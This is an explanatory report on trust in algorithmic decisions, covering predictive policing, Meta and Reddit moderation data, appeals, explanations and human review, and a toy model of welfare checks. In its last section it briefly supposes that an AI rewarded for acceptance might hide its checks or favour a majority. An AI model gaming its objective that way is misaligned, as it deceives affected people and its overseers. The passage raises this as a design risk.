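Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover place-based prediction, and police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban would therefore probably not have covered the Top600, which relied on arrests and prosecutions, but it might have covered a system that chose children because of their family lives.

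In Britain, by contrast, the government announced plans in August 2025 to introduce by 2030 an AI-assisted map predicting where crime is likely across England and Wales. Earlier that year, Amnesty International UK's report *Automated Racism* had called for a ban on predictive policing. The report found that almost three-quarters of British police forces were using such systems and argued that they repeated the racial bias in past policing.

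The case for using a good forecast is strong when the crime has a clear victim. Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police would be negligent if they ignored an accurate forecast of burglaries for fear of bias. In the Los Angeles trial, the forecasts came mainly from crimes that victims had reported, so the patrols went where people had asked for help. The case is weaker for drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves, and for lists of people who have not committed a serious crime.

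In the United States, some of the fiercest recent disputes have been about cameras that read licence plates. The cameras can alert officers when a wanted car passes, and police can search the records to see where a car has been, but the cameras don't make predictions. Austin, Texas, let its camera programme lapse in 2025 after public opposition. Denver's mayor kept the cameras running that year after the city council rejected a longer contract. Many opponents feared that federal immigration agents would use the records to find people, a fear that would be worse if the cameras read every plate correctly.

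## What happened in automated moderation?

Platforms record what people post before and after a removal, so researchers can see how users respond to a decision. That is rarely possible with police patrols or benefit checks. Most of this evidence suggests that automated decisions do not drive people away. Users whose posts are removed tend to keep posting and to break fewer rules afterwards. On Reddit, they are less likely to withdraw when a bot removes their post than when a human moderator does. But these studies did not compare users whose removed posts had broken the rules with users whose removed posts had not.

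### From a score to a removal

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes how Facebook enforces its rule against violence and incitement. A classifier gives each comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break the rule. If the score passes one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from everyone else unless they change a setting to show all comments. If it passes a higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment immediately and warns the commenter, who also can't post for a day if they have recently broken the rules.

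Facebook will make mistakes wherever it sets the thresholds. It acknowledges in its policy that people often threaten violence without meaning it, so a lower threshold catches more real threats but also more jokes. Users can report comments that the classifier misses. They can also appeal most removals, though not where there are extreme safety concerns, according to the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* from Meta, which owns Facebook.

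Volunteers run Reddit's communities, called subreddits, and use bots to enforce many of the simpler rules. Moderators often explain a removal in a public comment, which lets researchers link the removal to what the user did next.

### How many removals are mistakes?

People produced hundreds of billions of posts, comments and other items on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta removed less than 1 percent of them, and wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all items, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). But about one removal in ten was wrong. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, was just over 90 percent on Facebook and 87 percent on Instagram.

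Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day in total. If "hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion, Meta wrongly removed at most about one item in 3,800. At that rate, someone who posts or comments ten times a day could expect to lose about one item a year by mistake.

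The mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Someone who writes about war or sexuality may lose several posts, while someone who shares holiday photos may never lose one. Meta's figures count items rather than users, so they cannot show how uneven the spread is.

The figures also depend on human judgment, because Meta estimates precision by asking reviewers to label a sample of removals, sometimes with a third reviewer to settle disagreements. The estimate covers most of Meta's enforcement, but not all. A bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). In the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram (Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) has the latest figures).

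### When a correct removal looks wrong

Precision measures how often removals follow Meta's rules, not whether users think the rules make sense. Suppose a platform bans a slur even when members of the insulted group use it about themselves. Deleting such a post would be a mistake if the rules allowed that use, but under this ban it is correct and raises the platform's precision. Members of the group may still conclude that the platform is silencing the people it claims to protect.

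Footage of violence raises the same problem. A witness may post a video of an attack to let the world know about it. A platform that bans graphic violence can correctly remove the video, and the witness can reasonably feel that the platform has helped the attackers. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) cites legal scholars who complain that platforms often ignore what a post means locally and who is speaking to whom. A classifier that processes only text cannot take either into account.

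*The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, a guide by SMGI, a research group at Yale Law School, describes a milder case. A parent shares a photo of an unclothed child running through a sprinkler, and the platform asks the parent to remove it. The guide argues that most parents will happily comply if the platform explains that the rule protects children from predators. That seems plausible, but such an explanation would not help the witness whose video has disappeared, because they may understand the rule and still think it wrong.

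Users often disagree with removals. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. 18 percent accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37 percent did not understand the reason, and 29 percent expressed some frustration. Those who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair. Some of the removals were presumably correct, but the survey results do not show how people felt about those.

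### Does deleting a comment change behaviour?

The strongest evidence on automated removal comes from Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta. They analysed 412 million public comments that American adults made on Facebook in the summer of 2022. Comments that score just above the deletion threshold are much like those that score just below it, but Facebook is far more likely to delete them. The researchers could therefore calculate

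effect of deletion = jump in later behaviour at the threshold / jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold

If crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points, and people just above it later commit 0.06 fewer violations on average than people just below it, then a deletion prevents an average of 0.12 violations. The effect of a deletion is twice the difference between the two groups because crossing the threshold changed the outcome for only half of the comments.

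The table shows results for people with no recent violations and for threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time of deletion. The usual number is the average just below the threshold.

| | Usual number | Change after a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Comments by the author in the next week | 13 | −4.6 |
| Author's comments that Facebook then hid or deleted | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| Further comments in a short thread | 27.7 | −13.2 |
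| Further comments in the thread that Facebook hid or deleted | 1.5 | −0.95 |

In the first week, a deletion roughly halved the number of violations Facebook caught, partly because people commented less. Violations per comment also fell by about a quarter. Over four weeks, the fall in violations was still clear, but the fall in commenting was no longer statistically significant. If deletions had badly damaged people's relationship with Facebook, many would probably have stayed quiet or left.

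Some of these deletions were probably mistakes, because classifier confidence is lowest for deletions just above the threshold. Even so, people on average went back to commenting. The estimate for repeat offenders is too imprecise to show whether they did the same, and four weeks is too short to reveal resentment that builds over years.

Other people in short threads also broke fewer rules. Facebook gave them no sign that it had deleted anything, so fear of punishment cannot explain the change. They probably behaved better because the deletion left no threat on the page for them to answer.

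Hiding comments had no significant effect on what the commenters did next. The researchers suggest that hiding might work better at a different threshold. The commenters may also not have noticed that their comments were hidden, in which case they could not have learned from the sanction.

The study's main weakness is that Facebook's own systems largely determined what counted as a later violation. Someone who learned to phrase threats so that the classifier missed them would look like someone who had stopped making threats.

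### Do explanations and fair treatment help?

In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) used 32 million Reddit posts to examine whether explaining a removal leads to fewer removals later. According to SMGI's summary of the study, users who received explanations had fewer posts removed afterwards, and the researchers estimated that explaining every removal could cut the likelihood of later removals by 20 percent. Full comments worked better than short tags, and explanations from bots worked as well as those from humans. But subreddits that explain removals may also be better run in other ways, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

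Removal explanations may also affect people who merely see them. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* used 85.5 million posts from two large subreddits, r/AskReddit and r/science, to compare users who had commented in a thread containing a removal explanation with similar users who had not. Those who had commented in such a thread had probably seen the explanation, though the researchers could not tell who had actually read it. Those users later posted more and interacted more with others, but the quality of their posts did not significantly improve.

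The best test of cause and effect is a randomised trial on Facebook by Tyler and colleagues, which SMGI also describes. In the week after a removal, some users received a short lesson about the platform's rules. They broke the rules slightly less often than other users and submitted fewer appeals. They may have appealed less because they accepted the decision or because they thought an appeal was hopeless.

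The lesson may have worked simply because it told people what the rules were. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed users who had broken rules on hateful conduct, abuse or self-harm in the previous 30 days. A quarter said that Twitter (now X) had no rules about appropriate behaviour or that they weren't sure whether it did. Asked why they had posted the tweet, a third said they had thought it was appropriate, 18.5 percent said they were defending themselves or someone else, and only 1.6 percent said they had wanted to harm someone. Many of these people could follow the rules better once they knew them, whether or not they thought Twitter was fair.

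The same survey offers only weak support for the idea that fair treatment improves behaviour. People who thought the process had been fair were less likely to break the rules in the next 90 days, but earlier violations were about twice as good a predictor. The full model explained only 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. People who cared a lot about free speech were slightly more likely to reoffend, and those who cared about feeling safe were less likely to.

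Twitter invited 186,405 rule-breakers to take the survey, and 10,487 started it. It could not reach people who had already left or people it had banned, so the angriest users may be missing. Those who answered may also have judged the process by its result. Someone who thinks her tweet was harmless is unlikely to say that Twitter considered her point of view.

### Bots, contractors, experts and juries

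*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against a general aversion to automated decisions. The study covers 11.8 million moderation messages on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 and compares bots with individual moderators and with shared "modteam" accounts. It counts users as withdrawing if they posted far less after a post was removed, and as complying if they neither withdrew nor kept having posts removed.

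On average, users were an estimated 7 percentage points less likely to withdraw after a message from a bot than after one from an individual moderator, and 8.5 points less likely than after one from a shared account. Compliance was 4.5 and 7.8 points higher, respectively. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users see a bot as applying a rule and a person as passing judgment. A shared account may feel worst because users cannot tell who made the decision or whether anyone would listen to an appeal.

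Bots also get the easier cases. More than half of their messages were about problems with the account itself, such as its being too new, compared with about 15 percent of the messages from individual moderators. A user with a new account can comply just by waiting. Easier cases cannot be the whole explanation, because bots did better for every type of violation, and their advantage was largest for harmful or illegal content. But moderators may have handled the harder cases within each type. The researchers also could identify bots only by usernames that contained "bot" or "auto".

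The results also give only mixed support to the advice to explain more. Longer messages were associated with more repeat violations when the content was harmful or illegal. Explanations that gave reasons seemed to help most with formatting mistakes, which users can easily correct.

These findings seem to conflict with the survey experiments described earlier, in which people rated full automation as the least fair arrangement. People may dislike the idea of a machine deciding but take the decision less personally when one does. The stakes also differ, since a formatting error on Reddit matters much less than a welfare payment.

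In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users real posts with invented decisions to remove them or leave them up. They attributed each decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Afterwards, participants compared the four decision-makers.

| | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
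|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Half the participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial, but a third thought it was the least trustworthy, so participants evidently wanted more than neutrality. On a combined legitimacy score from 5 to 25, the expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 points higher than the jury. The algorithm's score did not differ significantly from that of the contractors, who do much of this work in practice.

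Participants' agreement with the decision mattered more than who made it. Each step up in agreement added about 1.9 points, slightly more than the gap between the experts and the algorithm. Pan and colleagues chose posts because they divided opinion, which probably made agreement matter more than it usually would. The participants were judging decisions about other people's posts, not their own.

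Katsaros and colleagues found the opposite, that people's sense of fairness was more closely linked to their views of the process than to their agreement with the decision. But they asked people how Twitter had treated them, while Pan and colleagues varied only a brief description of who had made the decision. Replacing an algorithm with a panel may do little for users who feel that no one has listened to them.

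### Coded language, hidden suppression and migration

Some users respond to moderation by changing their words instead of their behaviour. They misspell a banned term, replace it with an emoji or agree on a harmless-looking substitute. People with nothing to hide do this too. Someone who wants to discuss suicide may write "unalive" because she expects a filter to block the ordinary word. If the platform then treats the substitutes as suspicious, it may catch more evasion, but honest users will have to find new words, much as the welfare office burdened honest claimants when it raised its requirements.

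Users also develop theories about what platforms do in secret. A common one is that a platform has "shadowbanned" them, meaning it shows their posts to fewer people without telling them. Katsaros and colleagues cite research in which users called moderation confusing and frustrating and came up with their own explanations for it.

Such suspicions are sometimes right, since Facebook does hide some comments. But a user whose post gets no replies can rarely tell whether the platform hid it or people weren't interested. Users may therefore blame the platform for decisions it never made. Hiding comments had no measurable effect on their authors' behaviour, so the main case for it is that fewer people see the comments. A platform could keep that benefit and still tell authors that their comments were hidden.

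Other users move elsewhere. Research reviewed by Zhou and colleagues suggests that banning or restricting whole communities often displaces harmful behaviour instead of ending it, and that moderation sometimes increases people's engagement with extreme content. The original platform may look cleaner, but only because those users now post somewhere else. People who have lost their community have to move to keep talking to one another, so moving is not clear evidence of resentment.

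### Meta's retreat from automated enforcement

In late 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the company's error rates were too high and that it penalised too many people unfairly, The National News Desk reported. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop scanning for every kind of violation. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said such broad scanning had led to "too many mistakes and too much content being censored that shouldn't have been", according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025).

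Meta would now focus its automated scanning on illegal content and serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and rely more on users' reports for less serious violations. Tech Policy Press noted that Meta had also begun using large language models as a second check before removing some content. The changes came as Donald Trump was about to return to office and Republicans were accusing platforms of bias against conservatives, so accuracy may not have been the only motive.

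EFF, an American digital rights group, lists artists and advocates for sex workers, LGBTQ+ people and Palestinians among the long-standing critics of Meta's removals. It welcomed Meta's promise to rely less on automated flags and add staff for appeals, but wanted the company to protect marginalised users as well.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that in December 2024, one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes, excluding those for large-scale spam. After the change, Meta said it had halved its mistakes, and by the second quarter it reported a fall of more than 75 percent in the United States (*Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025)). But a platform can reduce mistakes by removing less. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta removed 3.4 million items for hateful conduct, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and acted on 5.1 million items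 of bullying or harassment, down from 7.9 million. Even if the same share of removals had been mistaken, wrongful removals for hateful conduct would have fallen by more than half.

### People harmed by too little moderation

People who receive threats can learn very little from a platform's precision, because it doesn't count the threats that the platform leaves up. Meta could reach almost 100 percent precision by removing only the most blatant posts. The targets of abuse are also decision subjects, since a decision to leave a post up affects them at least as much as it affects the post's author. In a 2020 Pew survey cited by Katsaros and colleagues, 41 percent of American adults said they had experienced online harassment.

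Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported more violent content, bullying and harassment on Facebook in the first figures after Meta's retreat. Later figures show no simple trend. Meta estimates that violent and graphic content that broke Facebook's rules fell from about 0.2 percent of content views to 0.15 percent in late 2025, then returned to 0.2 percent by the middle of 2026. Meta attributed the latest rise to world events, and a 2025 increase in bullying largely to changes in how its reviewers labelled samples.

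Relying on reports also gives more work to the people under attack. A user who receives abuse has to read it, report it and wait. If nothing happens, she may stop reporting, and the fall in reports could look like an improvement.

Meta has since begun to expand automation again, using better models. In late 2025 it said that large language models were better than its existing automation and its human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities. It plans to move much of its enforcement to such models over the next few years and keep human reviewers for the most sensitive cases. In 2026 it credited the models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from about 0.10 percent to 0.07 percent. More accurate models could help both people whose harmless posts are removed and people who receive abuse. But whether a group may use its own slur depends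 on the platform's rule, not on the model's accuracy.

### Account bans and appeals

Users have also protested about losing whole accounts, along with their photos, contacts and sometimes their customers. Meta's count of wrongful removals does not include these cases, because Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) defines that count as a number of content items. Meta's actions against fake accounts rose to 1 billion in the first quarter of 2025, from 631 million a year earlier, even as it removed fewer posts. If one in 10,000 of those actions were against real people's accounts, 100,000 people would have lost an account in three months.

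A ban can also outlast the reason for it. Meta said in December 2025 that it was reviewing banned accounts, partly to make sure it was not still enforcing policies that no longer existed. Someone still banned under an abandoned rule would have good reason to resent it, even if the original decision was correct.

In March 2026 Meta announced that its Oversight Board would examine for the first time how the company disables accounts. The board is a court-like body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions and publish reasons. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of the board's recommendations and promised to carry out 80 percent of them or explore whether it could.

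The preference for expert panels in Pan and colleagues' experiment suggests that a body like this could help Meta's legitimacy. Abiri thinks the help is limited because fair procedures can justify how a company moderates speech, but cannot explain why a private company should have so much power over public debate. A user who accepts the board's reasoning in every case could still object to that power.

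The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of these protections compulsory. Platforms must give users reasons for a removal, and larger platforms must also let them complain. Users can then take a dispute to an independent body, but its decision does not bind the platform. Very large platforms must publish regular reports. Meta says its reports include requests from EU governments, as well as reports from users and approved organisations that led to removals.

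Data on appeals and disputes can mislead, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they will win. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 30 percent of the wrongful removals but only 3 percent of the others, there will be 300 justified appeals and 270 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would overturn 53 percent of the appealed removals, although only 10 percent of all removals were wrong. The appeal data would also omit the other 700 wrongful removals.

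## What keeps or restores the trust of the people affected?

An operator that has lost people's trust can explain its decisions, let people appeal, have a human decide, involve people in the design, publish a register of its systems, or check fewer people and do it more gently. Experiments support explanations and appeals most clearly. But nearly all of these experiments measured opinions about imaginary decisions, and people sometimes approve of a remedy that doesn't change how the operator treats them.

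| Remedy | What a real version changes | What an empty version looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The person can spot a wrong fact or learn what to do differently | A letter that mentions only "applicable regulations" |
| Appeal | Someone can reverse the decision, ideally before the person loses money | The same system repeats its judgment on the same facts |
| Human reviewer | An official with time and authority can disagree with the system | An official approves whatever the system suggests |
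| Participation | The people affected can alter or stop the plan | Officials ask for views after they have decided |
| Public register | Outsiders can find a system's weaknesses and challenge it | A list of names and purposes |
| Fewer or gentler checks | Honest people lose less time and money | The same check with a politer letter |

### Three remedies in one experiment

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested explanations, appeals and human oversight together. The team, based mostly at Delft University of Technology, told 267 people about Kim, an invented customer whose bank had used an AI system to refuse a loan. The researchers randomly varied four things:

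- whether Kim learned how much each fact had counted and what would have led to approval;
- whether a bank employee checked the decisions the system was unsure about;
- whether Kim could object and add information, ask a different person to decide afresh, or do neither;
- whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

Explanations improved participants' ratings of the information Kim received, accounting for about 22 percent of the variation that the other factors did not explain. The chance to appeal improved ratings of the procedure, accounting for 14 percent. Human oversight had no detectable effect on those ratings, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it did. Oversight slightly lowered ratings of how consistent and unbiased the process was.

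The two kinds of appeal did equally well overall, mainly because participants could see that the bank might correct a mistake. Even with an appeal, participants tended to disagree that Kim had a voice or any influence. The table shows average ratings on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

| | Kim had a voice | Kim could influence the result |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
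| Object and add information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| New decision by another person | −0.65 | −1.30 |

In written comments, 47 participants wanted Kim to be able to discuss the case with a person. Filling in an objection form may not make people feel heard, which could help explain why a right of appeal did so little to win over British claimants in the survey by Dong and colleagues.

As in Martin and Waldman's experiments, participants were judging somebody else's case, and they did not know whether the refusal was right.

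### When a human makes the decision

Human oversight may have failed in the loan experiment because the employee did so little. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues gave the human a larger role in a later experiment, reported in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025). They first interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to holidaymakers, then asked 223 others about a city that used AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI assessed a reported address and the city sent a warning based on its output. In the other, a civil servant considered the AI's output and decided whether to send a warning.

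Participants rated the version with the civil servant as more capable, benevolent and honest, and rated its fairness about 1.25 points higher on a seven-point scale. Benevolence ratings rose from −1.68 to −0.49 on a scale from −3 to +3, so participants did not see even the human version as benevolent. Whether the city used public records or camera footage had no clear effect by itself, nor did the choice between fixed rules and estimated probabilities.

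The researchers think the results differed from those of the loan experiment partly because the civil servant made every final decision, while the bank employee only checked doubtful cases. The two studies also used different settings and measures, so this explanation needs a direct test.

Other evidence suggests that human judgment can help. *Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes experiments on child protection decisions with 3,245 Finnish citizens and 842 senior public administrators. Both transparency and human discretion increased perceived legitimacy, but the effects were larger among the administrators. Officials who judge a remedy by their own reaction may therefore overestimate its effect on citizens.

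A human reviewer can also share the system's mistakes. *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found that police officers followed AI recommendations that confirmed what they already thought. Such officers might reject a flag that looks wrong to them but would probably accept one that matched their prejudice. DWP reduces one version of this problem by not telling caseworkers when a model has referred a request for a benefit advance.

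### Good reasons and empty ones

The largest of these experiments tested how much explanation a refusal letter needs. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) presented 4,250 people in Germany with fictional decisions about moving an asylum seeker, allocating a daycare place and admitting a student to a master's programme. Some letters had an official's signature, while others stated that the decision was fully automated.

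In the daycare case, one group read only that the city could not offer the mother a place. A second group also read that the city had followed the "applicable regulations", and a third read a general description of the criteria. The remaining two groups read the criteria and a reason specific to the mother. One was told that the daycare centres she had chosen were full, and the other that she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away.

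The table shows how much each kind of reason raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, averaged across the three cases.

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Why this person was refused | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |

Individual reasons improved fairness ratings more for automated decisions than for human ones. People rated human decisions about half a point fairer than automated ones when given no reason or only a general one, but only about 0.2 points fairer when given an individual reason. An operator could therefore close much of this gap by giving individual reasons, without hiring people to make the decisions.

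But the phrase "applicable regulations" also raised ratings, although it gave the applicant no information. When a human refused the student a place, the phrase raised ratings as much as an individual reason did. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports a similar pattern in two experiments with 717 and 1,005 people, using a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to advise the public. Every kind of explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the system's recommendation. The paper suggests that people may appreciate the effort to explain.

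An operator that measured only trust could conclude that a meaningless explanation was worthwhile. A better test would be whether people who receive an explanation can find mistakes in their own files.

### Taking part in the decision

People may accept a decision more readily if they helped to make it or can see how others did. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues studied this with 181 Americans who voted on three proposals, such as a $30 minimum wage. About half had first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a display of where other people stood, with recordings of them describing their experiences. Every participant then learned that the vote had gone against them.

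The display increased trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not been interviewed, but by only about 0.18 among those who had. One standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average. The interview made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on trust by itself. The researchers suggest that people who had put more into the process may have been more bothered by losing.

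These were votes on general policies, so the results may not apply to someone whose benefits a city has stopped. They do suggest that asking for people's views can raise their expectations. Amsterdam's Participation Council persuaded the city to change Smart Check but not to stop it, and being consulted did not persuade the council's members to support it.

### Public registers

A public register tells people which systems an agency uses, but usually not why a system flagged them. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared these two kinds of openness in experiments about a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explaining a decision increased trust more than making the algorithm accessible did, although the effects varied between the two cases. *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the study in China.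 Explanations again increased trust, but accessibility mattered too, and the effects were larger where officials had more discretion.

Canada published its first register of federal AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Most entries describe internal tools and emphasise efficiency. About a fifth of the systems use personal information, and almost a quarter of the entries specify no data source.

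The researchers found that the entries rarely explain how staff learn to use a system or when they should overrule it. Many do not mention that the system could be wrong. For example, the border agency's tool for flagging high-risk travellers and goods uses 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. A traveller can find out that the tool exists, but this does little to help them challenge a flag. Das and colleagues call this "visibility without contestability".

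The study covered only the descriptions of the systems, so some departments may train their staff well without mentioning it. A register can also help people who never read it, if journalists or lawyers use it to investigate a system. Such openness may reduce trust, as it did when outsiders saw how weak Rotterdam's algorithm was, but that is a good result if the system did not deserve the trust.

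### Fewer or gentler checks

Doing fewer checks is the most direct way to reduce the burden on honest people, but it lets more incorrect claims through. If the invented welfare office flagged 500 people a year instead of 1,000, with the same precision, it would find only 100 incorrect claims instead of 200. The share of honest people flagged in group A would fall from 31 to about 16 percent, but they would still be about ten times as likely to be flagged as honest people in group B.

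Avoiding repeated checks on the same people could cost less. If the model flags the same people every year, exempting them for two years after a check that finds nothing would cut false flags over five years from 4,000 to 1,600. The office would lose nothing as long as those claims stayed correct. But some people might become careless once they knew they wouldn't be checked, just as participants in Kasper and Rablen's experiment declared less when they thought another audit was unlikely. Randomly checking a few exempt people would reduce that risk.

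None of the experiments described here tested whether fewer checks restore trust. The closest evidence is indirect. For example, the mild audits in Norway did not clearly make honest taxpayers less cooperative.

### Can a fair procedure pacify people with a just complaint?

If people accept bad results more readily after a fair hearing, an authority may find it easier to improve the hearing than the results. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of three decades of research, discusses this worry. It describes a case in which the lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but one warned that his client might refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, seated her on the witness stand in an empty courtroom and listened to her story. She then accepted the settlement.

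MacCoun also recalls an insurance executive who wanted to make meetings with customers more formal so that fewer of them would contest their claims. Critics such as Haney and Fox argue that a preoccupation with procedure distracts people from unfair outcomes. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) found that having a voice makes people think they will get what they want, so courtesy and a hearing may work partly by creating false hope.

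In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, the researchers decided every result in advance and chose which people appeared in the display so that average support matched that result. The recordings were real, but they increased trust in decisions that no group had made. The researchers did this to study how people react to losing, but a dishonest operator could use the same method to win support for a decision it had already made.

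People may value being heard for its own sake. When New Jersey required arbitration for some car accident lawsuits, the people involved rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning. But it is hard to know what people want from a procedure. MacCoun cites research in which people preferred whichever procedure seemed likely to give them the best result, but afterwards judged it by how well it had treated them.

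A stronger reply is that real procedures also catch errors. HMRC reversed some of its child benefit decisions after parents asked it to reconsider, so those parents got money as well as a hearing. Likewise, an honest claimant who is told which facts led to a flag can see which document would clear her.

Better hearings and explanations help less when a decision correctly applies a bad rule. Dutch parents could appeal against demands to repay all their childcare benefit, but for years the highest court upheld the rule behind those demands. Better hearings might have calmed the parents without saving them from debt. *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012), a law review article, argues that a legal system should care more about whether people think its results are just than whether they think its procedures are fair, in the uncommon cases where it can pursue only one. By that reasoning,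 the Dutch government should have changed the rule before working on how officials explained it.

MacCoun proposes testing for pacification by comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does. For example, an agency could ask claimants how likely an appeal is to succeed if the agency has made a mistake, then have independent reviewers check a sample of rejected appeals. If claimants were far too optimistic, they would be trusting the appeal process more than its results justify.

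### What the remedies cost

New Jersey introduced its arbitration programme in the 1980s to clear a backlog of court cases, but cases ended up taking longer. The programme covered claims worth up to $15,000, and either side could reject the result and go to trial. The share of cases ending in a private settlement fell from 92 percent to 45 percent as people chose a hearing instead, while the number of trials hardly changed. A welfare agency that makes appeals easy should likewise expect more of them, including from people who would otherwise have put up with a decision.

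Delay also matters to the people a decision affects. In the Delft loan experiment, 75 participants wanted more human involvement, but 47 saw speed as an advantage of leaving humans out. An appeal may be of little use to a claimant who cannot pay her rent while she waits for the answer.

Staff time is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. Talking for half an hour to each of the 23,700 parents whose cases HMRC had closed by July 2026 would have taken about 11,850 hours, or roughly seven people working full-time for a year. HMRC had to answer thousands of calls about the checks anyway, many of which might have been prevented by clearer letters and an earlier conversation.

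Explanations can also help people evade a system. The most useful kind tells a person what would have changed the result, which is also what someone needs to know to fake it. Claimants in the earlier paperwork example used the required score this way. An operator can limit the problem by explaining the facts behind a flag without revealing the exact threshold, but then honest people cannot tell how to avoid a check.

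### Missing evidence from real systems

Some of the best evidence that fair procedures change real behaviour comes from courts, not automated systems. MacCoun describes a study of arbitration in federal courts in nine American states. Whether people accepted an award or demanded a trial correlated more strongly with how fair they thought the hearing was than with the size of the award. They had their own money at stake, but the correlation does not prove that perceived fairness changed what they decided.

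None of this section's experiments on explanations, appeals or human reviewers followed people flagged by a system in actual use, so they cannot show whether any of these remedies makes a claimant more willing to report a change in her income or apply for help again. They also did not separate people flagged correctly from people flagged wrongly.

Agencies could learn more from the changes they already make. When HMRC repaired its child benefit checks, for example, it could have introduced the phone calls or the longer deadline for randomly chosen parents first and compared how many parents in each group replied, complained or lost money they were entitled to.

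## Should an AI system's objectives include the legitimacy people grant it?

An operator can add explanations, appeals and gentler checks around an AI system. The operator could also include people's trust in the system's alignment objective, meaning what its designers train or build it to achieve and the limits they place on it. An operator that depends on people's cooperation has good reason to treat any loss of cooperation the system causes as a harm. Rewarding the system for gaining acceptance is riskier, because the system could gain it by hiding its checks or by pleasing a majority at a minority's expense.

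### An office that looks ahead

Suppose a welfare office can set the intensity of its checks, *f*, anywhere from 0 (no checks) to 1. Checks bring in 10*f* − 5*f*² million euros a year. Each increase in *f* adds less than the one before, because the office checks the most suspicious claims first. A share *c* of claimants cooperate, for example by promptly reporting changes in their income, and their cooperation is worth 20*c* million euros a year.

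Every year, checks reduce cooperation by 0.05*f*, while a quarter of those who had stopped cooperating start again:

next year's *c* = *c* − 0.05*f* + 0.25(1 − *c*)

Cooperation settles where the loss equals the recovery, at *c* = 1 − 0.2*f*.

An office that considers only this year's results treats *c* as fixed and chooses *f* = 1, where the direct gain peaks at €5 million. The table compares that choice with *f* = 0.6, assuming everyone cooperates at the start.

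| | Cooperation at *f* = 1 | Total value at *f* = 1 | Cooperation at *f* = 0.6 | Total value at *f* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100% | €25.0m | 100% | €24.2m |
| Second year | 95% | €24.0m | 97% | €23.6m |
| Fourth year | 88% | €22.7m | 93% | €22.8m |
| Seventh year | 84% | €21.7m | 90% | €22.2m |
| Settled level | 80% | €21.0m | 88% | €21.8m |

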